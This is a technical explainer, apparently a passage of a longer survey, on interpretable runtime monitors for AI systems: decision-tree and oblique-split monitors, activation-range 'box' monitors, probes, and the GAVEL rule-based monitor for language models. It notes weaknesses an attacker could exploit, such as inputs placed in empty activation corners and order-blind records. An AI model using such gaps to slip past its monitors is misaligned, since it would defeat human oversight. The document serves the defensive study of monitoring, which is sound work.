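(The tree has to repeat the second test on both branches.) With oblique tests, the same method gives ten leaves.

A monitor's designer can use the same freedom if either label is acceptable for borderline actions. In the company agent example, suppose an alarm is optional when the sum of the scores is over 1.4 but not over 1.6. The five-leaf staircase from the section on tree size then makes no mistakes, whereas it misses 12% of the dangerous actions when the limit is exactly 1.5.

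This freedom can also remove too much. The cruise controller shrinks to two leaves, but Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) explain in *dtControl 2.0* that the car then only slows down until it reaches its minimum speed. It never hits the car in front, but it does nothing to keep up with it.

### Features that an expert supplies

For the same cruise controller, Ashok and colleagues found a much better tree in 2021 by using physics. After t seconds, the distance between the cars is

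d + (vf − vo)·t + ½·(af − ao)·t²

where d is the distance now, vf and af are the speed and acceleration of the car in front, and vo and ao are those of the controller's own car. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the controller's car speeds up for one more step and then brakes until both cars are at minimum speed. If the distance still exceeds the safety margin, it is safe to speed up now. A second test of the same kind checks whether it is safe to hold the current speed.

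With these formulas as tests, plus a few for the highest and lowest speeds, the tree has five splits and six leaves. It keeps every action that the original table permits, while the single-feature tree needed 494 leaves to do the same. The formulas aren't linear, so no oblique test can express them exactly.

Each test compares one computed number with a threshold, so it is a single-feature test on a new feature. In the company agent example, a team could define "exposure of sensitive data" as x1 + x2 and compare it with a single threshold. But somebody has to know the right formula. dtControl 2.0 helps somewhat by letting a user enter a formula with unknown constants for the program to fit, or propose a test and immediately see how much impurity it would leave.

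### Merging repeated parts of a tree

Large single-feature trees often contain the same subtree many times. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) store each repeated subtree once and let several branches lead to it. So that the repeats match, they take the tests from a tree that dtControl has learned and put them in the same order on every branch. They then search for a better order and remove branches that no case can reach, such as one that requires a temperature to be both at most 19 and over 20. Finally, they simplify the diagram further by allowing any output for states that the original table doesn't contain.

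The ten-room controller, with every permitted action kept, shrinks from 8,648 tests as a tree to 344 as a diagram, and the traffic controller shrinks from 6,286 to 2,350. The cartpole and dcdc controllers stay the same size, and the cruise controller only falls from 493 tests to 476. Across 25 controllers, the diagrams are 16% smaller than the trees on average. Some diagrams are larger because, unlike trees, they can't use a different order of tests on each branch. One controller for a planning problem grows from 2,490 tests to 3,635.

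Diagrams are especially compact for rules that depend on counting. The smallest exact tree for "most of 21 warning signs" has 705,432 leaves, but a diagram only has to track how many signs have been present and how many absent. It can stop when either count reaches 11, so 121 tests are enough, one for each of the 11 × 11 pairs of counts from 0 to 10. For the staircase along x1 + x2 = 1.5, a diagram is no smaller than a tree, because each step has its own threshold and no part repeats.

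Chakraborty and colleagues also tried oblique tests, but these led to less sharing and larger diagrams. They kept to single-feature tests, which they consider easier to interpret.

### Splits and scores that fit on a chart

People can inspect a test on two features by plotting it, whatever shape its boundary has. Some learners therefore allow oblique splits but limit each to two features. Such a tree can express the company agent's boundary with one split. With three scores, no finite number of these splits can reproduce the boundary exactly, because each split runs parallel to the axis of the score it leaves out.

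*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) keeps each split on a single feature but makes the split more flexible. Each node applies a function f to one feature and sends the case left if f(x) ≤ 0. The function can rise and fall several times, so a single node can separate "before 6:00 or after 22:00" from the rest of the day, which takes two ordinary splits. A reader can check the node by looking at a graph of f. In one small example, a tree with two such nodes replaces an ordinary tree with six splits. Upadhya and Cohen prove that their trees never need more nodes than ordinary trees, and that the saving can be arbitrarily large.

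These functions don't help with oblique boundaries. Each leaf restricts every feature separately, even if the permitted values now form several intervals. The earlier proof that a single-feature tree can't reproduce the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 therefore still applies.

A second version of the method allows functions of two features, which can express that line and also curved boundaries. To save time, the learner first groups the values of each feature separately, then checks how well the combined groups of each pair separate the labels. It fits a full function only for the pairs that do this best. This should also find the XOR of two features, as long as the learner splits each feature at all, because each combined group then contains only one label, even though neither feature is informative alone. A penalty on pairs makes the learner use single-feature functions unless a pair is clearly better.

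Additive scores can use pairs in the same way. Researchers call an additive score with curved terms a generalized additive model, and a reader can look at the graph of each term separately. With pairwise terms, an alarm sounds when

f1(x1) + … + fd(xd) + f12(x1, x2) + f13(x1, x3) + … > t

and a heat map can show each pairwise term. One such term is enough for XOR, because it can be 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they agree. Two are enough for "(a and b) or (c and d)", which no purely additive score could express.

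Pairwise terms can't express "an odd number of three signs are present". Each combination of values for two of the signs occurs once among the four dangerous cases and once among the four safe ones. Every term therefore has the same total over both groups, although the dangerous cases would need a higher one. A model with many pairs also becomes long. Ten features have 45 pairs, so a reader might face ten graphs and 45 heat maps. Each chart is clear, but a person can hardly add up 55 values by eye.

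### What a smaller tree asks of its reader

Almost all these comparisons measure readability by counting nodes or leaves. Murthy and colleagues warn in a footnote that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information, because each of its tests is more complex. A single-feature test has two items to read, the feature and the threshold, while an oblique test on d features has up to d weights and a threshold.

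| Problem | Features | Single-feature tree | Oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim stars and galaxies (OC1) | 14 | 28 splits, 57 items | 12 splits, 180 items |
| Cruise controller (logistic regression) | 3 | 493 splits, 986 items | 391 splits, 1,564 items |
| Ten-room heating (logistic regression) | 10 | 8,648 splits, 17,296 items | 73 splits, 803 items |

The OC1 figures are averages over many trees, and the item counts for oblique trees are upper limits, since some weights may be zero. By this count, the oblique trees for the stars and the cruise controller are smaller but have more items to read. For the ten-room controller, the oblique tree is much smaller by either measure.

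Some tests are also harder to understand than others. Ashok and colleagues note that weights chosen by an algorithm can make a tree harder to explain. In their example, a colour feature has the values red, blue and green, coded as 0, 1 and 2. An oblique test might add half of this code to another feature, and the result would then depend on the arbitrary order of the colours. Upadhya and Cohen consider oblique trees hard to interpret on most data sets because each test involves so many features.

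A weighted sum is easiest to justify when it has few features and they share a natural scale. With the rule "sensitivity plus exposure over 1.5", an operator can see that an action with a total of 1.6 would pass if its exposure were 0.1 lower. With the 125-leaf staircase, the operator would have to trace several paths to learn this, and an auditor would have 124 thresholds to check. But if the sum had 14 terms, some of them negative, low values on some features could mask a high value on another. A path of single-feature tests at least shows which conditions led to the alarm.

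Readable trees have exposed real errors. Ashok and colleagues used a very small tree for the cruise controller and noticed that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away, which turned out to be a bug in the model of the system. People would probably have missed this in a table with 295,615 rows. But the tree was easy to read because it was tiny, so this example isn't evidence for either kind of test.

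Evidence from human readers also mostly concerns size. Upadhya and Cohen cite an empirical finding that how well people understand a tree depends strongly on the depth of its paths and the number of its leaves. This supports replacing a large tree with a smaller one of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether a person would work faster or make fewer mistakes with one weighted sum than with dozens of thresholds. Chakraborty and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they assess how explainable their diagrams are by counting tests and shared parts, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the best.

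Without such evidence, a team has to decide for itself how much to favor simplicity, and dtControl 2.0 lets the user set this as a number. The program divides the impurity that each split would leave by a priority between 0 and 1, then picks the split with the lowest result. If single-feature tests have priority 1 and oblique tests have priority ½, the program uses an oblique test only when it leaves less than half as much impurity as the best single-feature test. In the company agent example, the test "is x1 + x2 over 1.5?" leaves no impurity, so the program will choose it at any priority above zero if the search finds it.

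## Monitors that check each neuron against its own range

The features in the examples so far had names, such as the sensitivity of data or the temperature of a room. A monitor of a neural network can also use features without names. A neural network computes its answer in layers of neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, which the next layer uses as input. A monitor can learn the usual range of each activation and raise an alarm when an activation falls outside its range.

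Such a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, which may or may not be dangerous. An image classifier always picks one of the classes it has learned, even for an image that belongs to none of them, and its confidence score does not reliably flag such images. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to read handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a probability of at least 95% to one of the digits.

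### How a box monitor works

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build their monitor from the network's own training data:

1. Run the network on the training data and record the activations of a late layer, keeping only the inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group the recorded activations into clusters of similar ones.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
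4. When a new input arrives, let the network classify it, then check whether its activations lie in at least one box of the predicted class. If they don't, raise an alarm.

They watch late layers because activations there tend to be similar for inputs of the same class. They choose the number of clusters by adding one at a time until the spread within clusters hardly shrinks.

In their two-neuron example, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigns an input to this class with activations of 0.02 and 0.45, the monitor raises an alarm because 0.45 is above the second neuron's range. With one box per class, the method is an any-alarm monitor whose ranges depend on the predicted class. Using several boxes per class makes it more flexible, because the permitted range of one neuron depends on the values of the others.

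A box for d neurons is stored as 2d numbers, however large the training set, and checking an input against it takes at most 2d comparisons. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. It never rejects an input used to build it, and additional training data can only widen existing boxes. An auditor can recompute every limit from the training data, and the monitor can list which neurons were out of range for each box that rejects an input.

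A neuron's range is easy to check but harder to interpret. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, traced activations back to the parts of the image that caused them. For a 20 km/h speed sign, the area that caused a neuron's highest activations overlapped considerably with the area that caused its lowest. Someone checking a rule such as "neuron 17 must stay below 0.39" may therefore have no idea what the rule means.

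Boxes also help with formal verification. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2023 tutorial that proving the last few layers never produce an unsafe output is much easier if the proof only has to cover activations inside a box. The monitor then checks during operation that the activations stay inside the box.

### The original experiments

Henzinger and colleagues simulated unfamiliar inputs by training networks on only some of the classes in a data set and then testing them on every class. They used four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They published the detection rates as bar charts without exact figures.

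The simplest alternative, rejecting an input if the network's confidence was below 90% or 99%, worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. On the digits, monitoring several layers caught more unfamiliar images than monitoring any single layer when the network had been trained on few classes, but with many classes, monitoring the last hidden layer alone was precise enough.

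False alarms depended mainly on the amount of data. When Henzinger and colleagues also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes, the false alarms disappeared, while detection often barely changed. This shows what would happen if more data no longer enlarged the boxes, but a real monitor can't learn from its future inputs. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for tight boxes, so the researchers used larger clusters and widened each box by 10%.

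### The empty part of the box

Suppose two activations each range from 0 to 1 but always stay within 0.1 of each other. On a graph, the training data fill a diagonal band. The box around them is the whole square, and the two empty triangles beside the band have sides of 0.9, so the data fill

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

or 19% of the box. The monitor accepts the point (0.05, 0.95), because each value is common by itself, although the two activations have never differed by more than 0.1.

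The empty share of the box grows quickly with the number of neurons. If three activations always stay within 0.1 of one another, the data fill 2.8% of the box. With ten, they fill about one part in a hundred million. Researchers who calculate what a network can output face the same problem. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that boxes can include combinations of values that the network can't produce together, even though each value is possible on its own.

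Cheng and colleagues look for these empty regions in the corners of the box. They mark a narrow band at each end of every neuron's range. A corner is a region where every neuron's activation is in one of its two bands, so a box for d neurons has 2^d corners. They call a corner supported if at least one training input falls into it. In the two-neuron example, with bands 0.1 wide, the corners where both activations are low or both are high are supported. The other two are empty, and (0.05, 0.95) lies in one of them.

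With 40 neurons, a box has about 1.1 trillion corners, and MNIST's 60,000 training images can support at most 60,000 of them. Almost every corner is empty, so the search has to pick out those farthest from any training data. It works as follows:

1. Turn each activation into a short string of bits. With three bits, 000 stands for the low band, 111 for the high band, and 001 and 011 for the lower and upper half of the range between them.
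2. Join the strings of all neurons into one string per training input, and store the whole set in a decision diagram.
3. Generate the strings of all corners in the same form and remove those that occur in the training data.
4. Remove every corner that differs from some training string by no more than a chosen number of bits.

Values further apart differ in more bits, so the last step removes corners that have training data nearby. For example, it removes the corner 111000 if a training input has the string 011000, which differs by one bit.

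Cheng and colleagues applied this to a digit classifier with 40 monitored neurons and a traffic sign classifier with 84. For each network, they picked ten points in each of 1,000 empty corners and fed them directly to the layers after the monitored one. The networks made confident predictions for many of these points, so the monitor would accept answers there that no similar training input supports.

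They then retrained only those later layers, so that the boxes remained valid, to give every class the same probability in the empty corners. The retrained digit network did so for the sampled points, and its accuracy on test images barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%. But they apparently checked only the corners they had used for retraining, a tiny fraction of the total.

It is less clear how often a real input would land in an empty corner. Cheng and colleagues altered images step by step to push their activations into a chosen corner. In one case, the altered image reached the corner and the network classified a 1 as a 4. When the bands were narrow, the method often had trouble reaching the corner, though this doesn't prove that no image can. An attacker can therefore search the empty space for inputs that fool the monitor, but the volume of that space is a poor guide to how many ordinary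 inputs the monitor will miss. Empty corners can also make a safety proof fail because of activations that never occur, since a proof for the whole box has to cover them too.

### More and smaller boxes

Clustering removes part of the empty space. Suppose we cut the diagonal band into vertical strips of equal width and draw a box around the data in each. Two boxes cover 60% of the square, five cover 36%, and ten cover 28%. Two are enough to reject the point (0.05, 0.95). But the number of boxes needed, like the number of leaves in a tree, grows quickly when many neurons vary together.

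Smaller clusters also cause more false alarms. If a cluster contains m training inputs, a new input of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the order of the m + 1 values for a neuron. It therefore falls outside the neuron's range with probability 2/(m + 1). With 40 neurons, the average number of neurons out of range for a familiar input is:

| Boxes for 6,000 training inputs | Inputs per box | Neurons out of range, on average |
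|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 600 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 60 | 1.3 |

This ignores that the clusters were chosen to fit the training inputs, and that a new input may also fit a neighbouring box. To reduce false alarms, some monitors raise an alarm only if several neurons leave their ranges. They still miss inputs in empty corners, where every neuron is in range.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how much empty space clustering removes. They divide the single large box into a grid of equal cells and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example, five training points give a 5 × 5 grid. One small box touches four cells and the other touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. The monitor no longer accepts the other 72% of the large box.

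Their monitor has a second set of boxes, built from training inputs that the network misclassified. The verdict is "uncertain" if an input falls into both kinds of box. Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate its correct decisions from its mistakes. A team can shrink the clusters until these verdicts become rare, but someone still has to decide what the system should do when one occurs.

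Wu and colleagues tested 480 such monitors on a digit classifier, using 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Coarse boxes produced very few false alarms but a great many misses. Smaller boxes greatly reduced the misses for some digits, but cluster size made no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9. If the clusters are too small, a box may contain a single training input, and the monitor then merely memorises its data. The best layer to watch was usually the output layer for digits but the fourth from the end for clothing.

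### Storing on-off patterns

Another approach stores combinations directly but keeps only one bit per neuron. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, use networks in which a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. They record whether each neuron is on or off for every correctly classified training input, and store these patterns by class. The monitor raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored one by more than a chosen number of neurons.

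If two neurons are always both on or both off, the stored patterns are 11 and 00, and the monitor flags 10 and 01. A single box would accept all four. But one bit per neuron is too coarse for the example with two activations within 0.1 of each other, where both neurons are on for nearly every input, including (0.05, 0.95). Raising the threshold for "on" from 0 to 0.5 doesn't help, because (0.05, 0.95) then has the pattern 01, and so do training inputs such as (0.48, 0.55). Two bits per neuron would be enough, because they divide each range into quarters, and no training input has one activation in the lowest quarter and the other in the highest.

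Cheng and colleagues measured how often the monitor flagged images from the same source as the training data, and how many of the flagged images the network had misclassified. For traffic signs, they monitored only the stop sign class, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Network | Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
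| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit network misclassified 1.19% of images. The figures imply that the strictest monitor flagged about 69% of these mistakes and the most tolerant only 16%. The trade-off was better for stop signs, where allowing three neurons to differ instead of none cut alarms by 86% but kept three quarters of the correct ones.

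The main drawback is memory use. Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a decision diagram, which in practice can handle about 200 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory at 84 neurons on a computer with 8 GB. For the digits, the pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. Boxes took 8 and 2 seconds while watching four layers instead of one. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a later version that stores the patterns in plain tables instead of a diagram and compares them in parallel on graphics processors. With either version, a person can see which stored pattern is closest to the one that raised an alarm, but can't read thousands of patterns as a single rule.

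### Limits on pairs, and distances that use correlations

The most direct way to fit the diagonal band is to limit the difference between the two activations. Shapes called octagons add limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. In the two-neuron example, an octagon fits the band exactly, and an alarm can still be traced to the pair that caused it. But for 40 neurons, the number of limits rises from 80 to 3,200. Henzinger and colleagues tested octagons on the digits and found that boxes caught more unfamiliar images with fewer false alarms. The boxes also took 2 seconds instead of 121. However, they covered four layers and the octagons only one, so the comparison doesn't show that limits on pairs are useless.

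The Mahalanobis distance uses all pairs at once. It measures how far an input is from the average, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. If the data are spread evenly over the diagonal band, each activation of the point (0.05, 0.95) is only 1.6 standard deviations from its average, but the difference between the two activations is 15.8 standard deviations from its own average. The point's Mahalanobis distance is also 15.8. No point in the band has a distance above 2.4, so any threshold between 2.4 and 15.8 separates this point from the band.

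For 1,000 neurons, the covariance matrix has about half a million distinct entries, while a box has 2,000 limits. An alarm gives only one large distance and doesn't identify a single neuron that is out of range. The usual version also assumes that the classes form elliptical clouds of the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that real networks can violate these assumptions badly, because the overall size of the activations varies a lot between inputs. They scale each list of activations to length 1 before computing the distance. Across 44 networks, this consistently improved detection and outperformed other recent methods.

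A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the activations of training inputs and measures the distance from a new input's activations to the nearest stored ones. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so it follows any boundary with enough data, but its memory use grows with the training set. It can show an operator similar training examples, but it has no rules to read.

### Ranges against correlations in recent tests

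In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) compare their own improved box monitor with both kinds of distance. For a class with n training images, they build about √n boxes. They count how many values fall outside each box's ranges and use the lowest count as the score. A second version averages the scores for all classes, weighting each score by the probability the network gives that class.

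The table shows the percentage of the time that each monitor scores a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. "Far" images differ strongly from the training data and "near" ones resemble it. ResNet and ViT are two kinds of image classifier, and ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, ResNet: far | near | ImageNet, ResNet: far | near | ImageNet, ViT: far | near |
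|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 89.7 | 84.2 | 74.3 | 55.4 | 92.6 | 79.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, a stronger variant | 92.2 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 77.0 | 92.6 | 80.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.0 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 71.1 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| Boxes, predicted class only | 94.5 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 75.5 | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 94.5 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

Boxes do at least as well as the distances in most columns, although they ignore correlations within each box. One likely reason is that most unfamiliar images push at least some of the many values out of range. The Mahalanobis distance does slightly better than boxes only for far images on ViT.

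But the boxes had other advantages. On ResNet, they also used summaries of earlier layers. When Yahiaoui and colleagues restricted them to the layer just before the output, their score for far images on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.5 to 92.5, which is between the two Mahalanobis variants and nearest neighbour. Yahiaoui and colleagues also scaled most values by the overall size of the layer's activations, so each range depends partly on the other neurons. Müller and Hein had found that a similar step helps the Mahalanobis distance, but the main comparison doesn't include their version. The results show that many small boxes can compete with methods that use correlations, but they don't show that correlations are unimportant.

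Adding boxes improved detection on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, it made detection of near images slightly worse, probably because the extremes of a small cluster are unreliable.

Yahiaoui and colleagues note that no method has performed best on every data set and network, so a team has to test monitors on its own system. *Monitizer* (2024) presents a free tool for this, with 19 monitors that it tunes to the user's objective. The choice of monitor matters most when unfamiliar inputs are easy to recognise. On ImageNet with ResNet, when monitors have to catch 95% of the far images, the averaged boxes flag 22% of familiar images, compared with 34% for nearest neighbour and 63% for the original Mahalanobis distance. When they have to catch 95% of the near images, every monitor in the table flags at least 65% of familiar images.

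## Monitors that apply logical rules to concepts inside a language model

Whether a boundary is oblique depends on which features describe the cases. In the company agent example, if an engineer adds the feature s = x1 + x2, the oblique boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5 becomes the single threshold s = 1.5.

But if s replaces x1, the rule "sensitivity over 0.75" becomes s − x2 > 0.75. This is an oblique test on the new features, so a tree now has to approximate it with a staircase. The engineer could keep all three features, but each added sum only helps with boundaries in one direction. In the extreme case, a feature called "danger" could equal 1 for dangerous cases and 0 for all others, and one test on it would express the condition for danger, however complex. The number of tests in a monitor is therefore a poor measure of its simplicity unless the features are simple too.

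### Probes as hidden combinations

Many monitors of language models use features that already combine thousands of numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token. A linear probe reduces such a list to one score. *A is for Absorption* (2024) defines it as a simple linear classifier trained on a network's activations, typically by logistic regression. With D activations, the score is

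w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + wD·zD

where the z's are the activations and the w's are the learned weights. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, train probes like this to recognise harmful requests. For Gemma-3-27B, one of the language models they use, D is 5,376. Someone who reads the monitor finds a single test, "is the harm score over the threshold?" In terms of the activations, it is an oblique test with 5,376 weights.

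A tree of tests on single activations couldn't realistically replace the probe. If all the activations mattered and the cases filled the whole space, halving the tree's error would multiply its number of leaves by about 2^5,375. Real activations fill only a small part of the space, but a tree small enough to read is still very unlikely.

The probe combines the activations inside the feature, which makes the combination harder to inspect. An operator can calculate each activation's exact contribution to a score, wi·zi. But most activations have no meaning that a person could name, and thousands of small contributions can partly cancel. An auditor can read the threshold but can't tell from the weights which requests will score above it.

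Two monitors that both have a "harm score" could also differ in how their probes handle a text with many tokens. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over all tokens in a request. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that one form of averaging, which first scales each token's activations to the same length, worked much worse than using the last token alone.

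### How GAVEL builds its features

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies readable rules to learned features of this sort, an approach modelled on the rule sets that computer security teams share to detect attacks. Its features are 23 "cognitive elements", each meant to capture one aspect of what the language model is doing. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money; three are tasks, such as creating content; six are behaviours, such as making threats; and seven are topics, such as taxation.

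The researchers train the detector for these elements as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes 300 short texts for each element.
2. The monitored model receives each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising the text.
3. For each token of the revision, a program records the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In Mistral-7B, the main model in the tests, it uses 14 middle and later layers.
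4. A small neural network learns to estimate, from five tokens at a time, the probability that each element is present.

An element is therefore a more complicated combination than a linear probe. It is a nonlinear function of over 200,000 activations.

Each training text counts as an example of one element and as a counterexample for the other 22. Rozenfeld and colleagues label texts this way because 23 elements allow about 8.4 million combinations, too many to write examples for each. But some texts contain more than one element. One of their sample texts for "threaten" warns that the reader will regret not paying, which is arguably also a demand for money. The detector learns to treat this text as containing no such demand.

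Even so, the detector reported more than one active element on some tokens in 54% of the malicious dialogues it caught. This figure is based on the detector's own output, so it doesn't show that the elements were really there.

The choice of activations can matter as much as the rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a second detector on activations from another part of the same layers and left the rules unchanged, so an auditor who read only the rules would have found no difference between the two monitors. The second detector caught 31% of racist dialogues, compared with 100% for the main detector. Its false-alarm rate for e-commerce scams was 47%, compared with 14% for the main detector.

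### The nine rules

GAVEL keeps a record with one yes/no entry per element. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the element appears on any token within a chosen window, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation. The rules then combine these entries. The rule for phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information or clicking malicious links) is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

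This means the model must have created some content, such as an email. The conversation must also contain an instruction to click or enter something, an instruction to provide something, or personal information.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also write this rule in a syntax close to plain English, but that version has "grant" where the formula has "provide or give", which their list treats as a separate element. A reader can find this mismatch by comparing two lines, while a similar error among 5,376 probe weights would be nearly impossible to notice.

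In the full set of rules, "any instruction" stands for any of the seven instructions to the user:

| Target | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | write a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial AND (emotional OR posing as human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
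| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics |
| Racist content | create content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | emotional AND (any instruction OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR posing as human) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction |

GAVEL's nine rules are all conjunctions, though some contain alternatives. Expanding these alternatives gives 36 conjunctions of two or three elements each. No element can raise an alarm alone, so GAVEL isn't an any-alarm monitor.

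Eight of the nine rules could also be written as rule lists with one test per rule. For phishing, the list would be "if no content, no alarm; if click, alarm; if provide, alarm; if personal information, alarm; otherwise, no alarm". The romance rule can't be written as such a list or as a weighted sum of the elements. An instruction to buy something plus trust-building satisfies the rule's second and third parts, and so does an instruction to send something plus posing as human. The two instructions together don't satisfy both parts, and neither does trust-building plus posing as human. The two pairs that should raise an alarm contain the same four elements as the two that shouldn't, so no weighted sum can separate them.

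A weighted sum can't express the whole rule set for the same reason. The rules for SQL injection and tax scams together have the form "(a and b) or (c and d)".

GAVEL can also give a rule a continuous score. For a conjunction of k elements, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

(P1·P2·…·Pk)^(1/k)

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 0.52, which passes a threshold of 0.5 even though the second probability alone would not. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 0.10. A missing element lowers the score less in a longer rule. For example, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.21. The logarithm of the score is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities, so a threshold on the score is an oblique test if the features are log probabilities and a curved boundary if they are the probabilities themselves.

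### What a record of presence loses

Any two conversations with the same record get the same verdict, whatever the rules are. If one is harmful and the other harmless, the features are inadequate in Quinlan's sense, and no set of rules can classify both correctly.

The record doesn't preserve order. Suppose the company agent's record had one element for reading customer data and another for sending an outside message. The record would be the same whether the agent read the customer list before or after writing to a contractor, but the agent could have leaked the list in that message only if it read the list first.

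The record also doesn't show who did what to whom. The tax scam rule is meant to catch a model that poses as a tax official and threatens its victim. But a user might ask for help with a letter that threatens a landlord with legal action, then ask whether the legal fees are tax-deductible. If the detector marks both "threaten" and "taxation", the rule raises an alarm, although the threat had nothing to do with taxes and the user wasn't its target. Similarly, a database lesson could include a correct query and a discussion of a broken one, which are the two elements of the SQL injection rule.

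Long conversations make such coincidences more likely. Suppose two unrelated elements each appear in 1% of five-token segments, independently of each other. A conversation of 100 tokens has 20 segments, and the chance that both elements appear somewhere in it is

(1 − 0.99^20)² = 0.033

or 3.3%. With 1,000 tokens, it rises to 75%. If the rule required both elements in the same segment, the chance would be only 2% even for the longer conversation. None of the nine rules uses "not", so nothing later in a conversation can cancel an alarm.

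A shorter window reduces these coincidences but misses dangers whose parts are far apart, such as a romance scam in which the scammer builds trust over many exchanges before asking for money. A designer could also add features for order, such as "sent a message after reading customer data", but 23 elements give 506 ordered pairs, so the designer would have to pick the ones that matter. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention shorter and adaptive windows and leave better tracking of long or changing violations to future work.

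### How well GAVEL performed

The main tests used synthetic dialogues of 7 to 18 exchanges, which GPT-4.1 wrote and GPT-5 checked. Each of the nine categories had 150 harmful dialogues, 50 of which were used only to set thresholds, and 500 harmless dialogues on similar subjects. For racism, the harmless dialogues included questions about the culture or history of an ethnic group.

GAVEL's balanced accuracy averaged 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of harmful dialogues caught and the share of harmless ones let through. Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model, averaged 0.93, and a classifier that Rozenfeld and colleagues trained to recognise the nine categories directly from activations averaged 0.92. GAVEL's lead over this classifier came mostly from phishing (0.97 against 0.82) and elections (0.98 against 0.75). The classifier did better on SQL injection and tax scams.

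This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The category classifier was trained on 9,000 malicious dialogues and no harmless ones, so it couldn't learn to tell them apart, and it flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues in the phishing category. GAVEL's detector wasn't trained on harmless dialogues either, but the people who wrote its rules knew how phishing differs from ordinary email. A classifier trained on both kinds of dialogue would have been a stronger baseline.

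The category classifier raised fewer false alarms than GAVEL on ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of instructional dialogues, and 0.8% of those from DialogSum, a collection of everyday ones, while the category classifier flagged 3% and 0%. GAVEL may have flagged more of UltraChat because "create content" appears in four of its nine rules, and instructional dialogues probably contain many requests for content. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with GAVEL's false-alarm rate on UltraChat would raise about 880 false alarms in 10,000 conversations and catch nine or ten harmful ones.

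Some false-alarm rates in the appendix are also higher than those in the main results:

| Category | Main results | Comparison with GPT-4 | Comparison of activation sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Racism | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Tax scam | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 0% | 4% | 14% |

A 14% false alarm rate on 500 harmless dialogues would mean 70 false alarms, while the main results have almost none. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't explain the differences, which could come from different thresholds or separate training runs. The near-zero rates in the main table may therefore depend on a particular setup.

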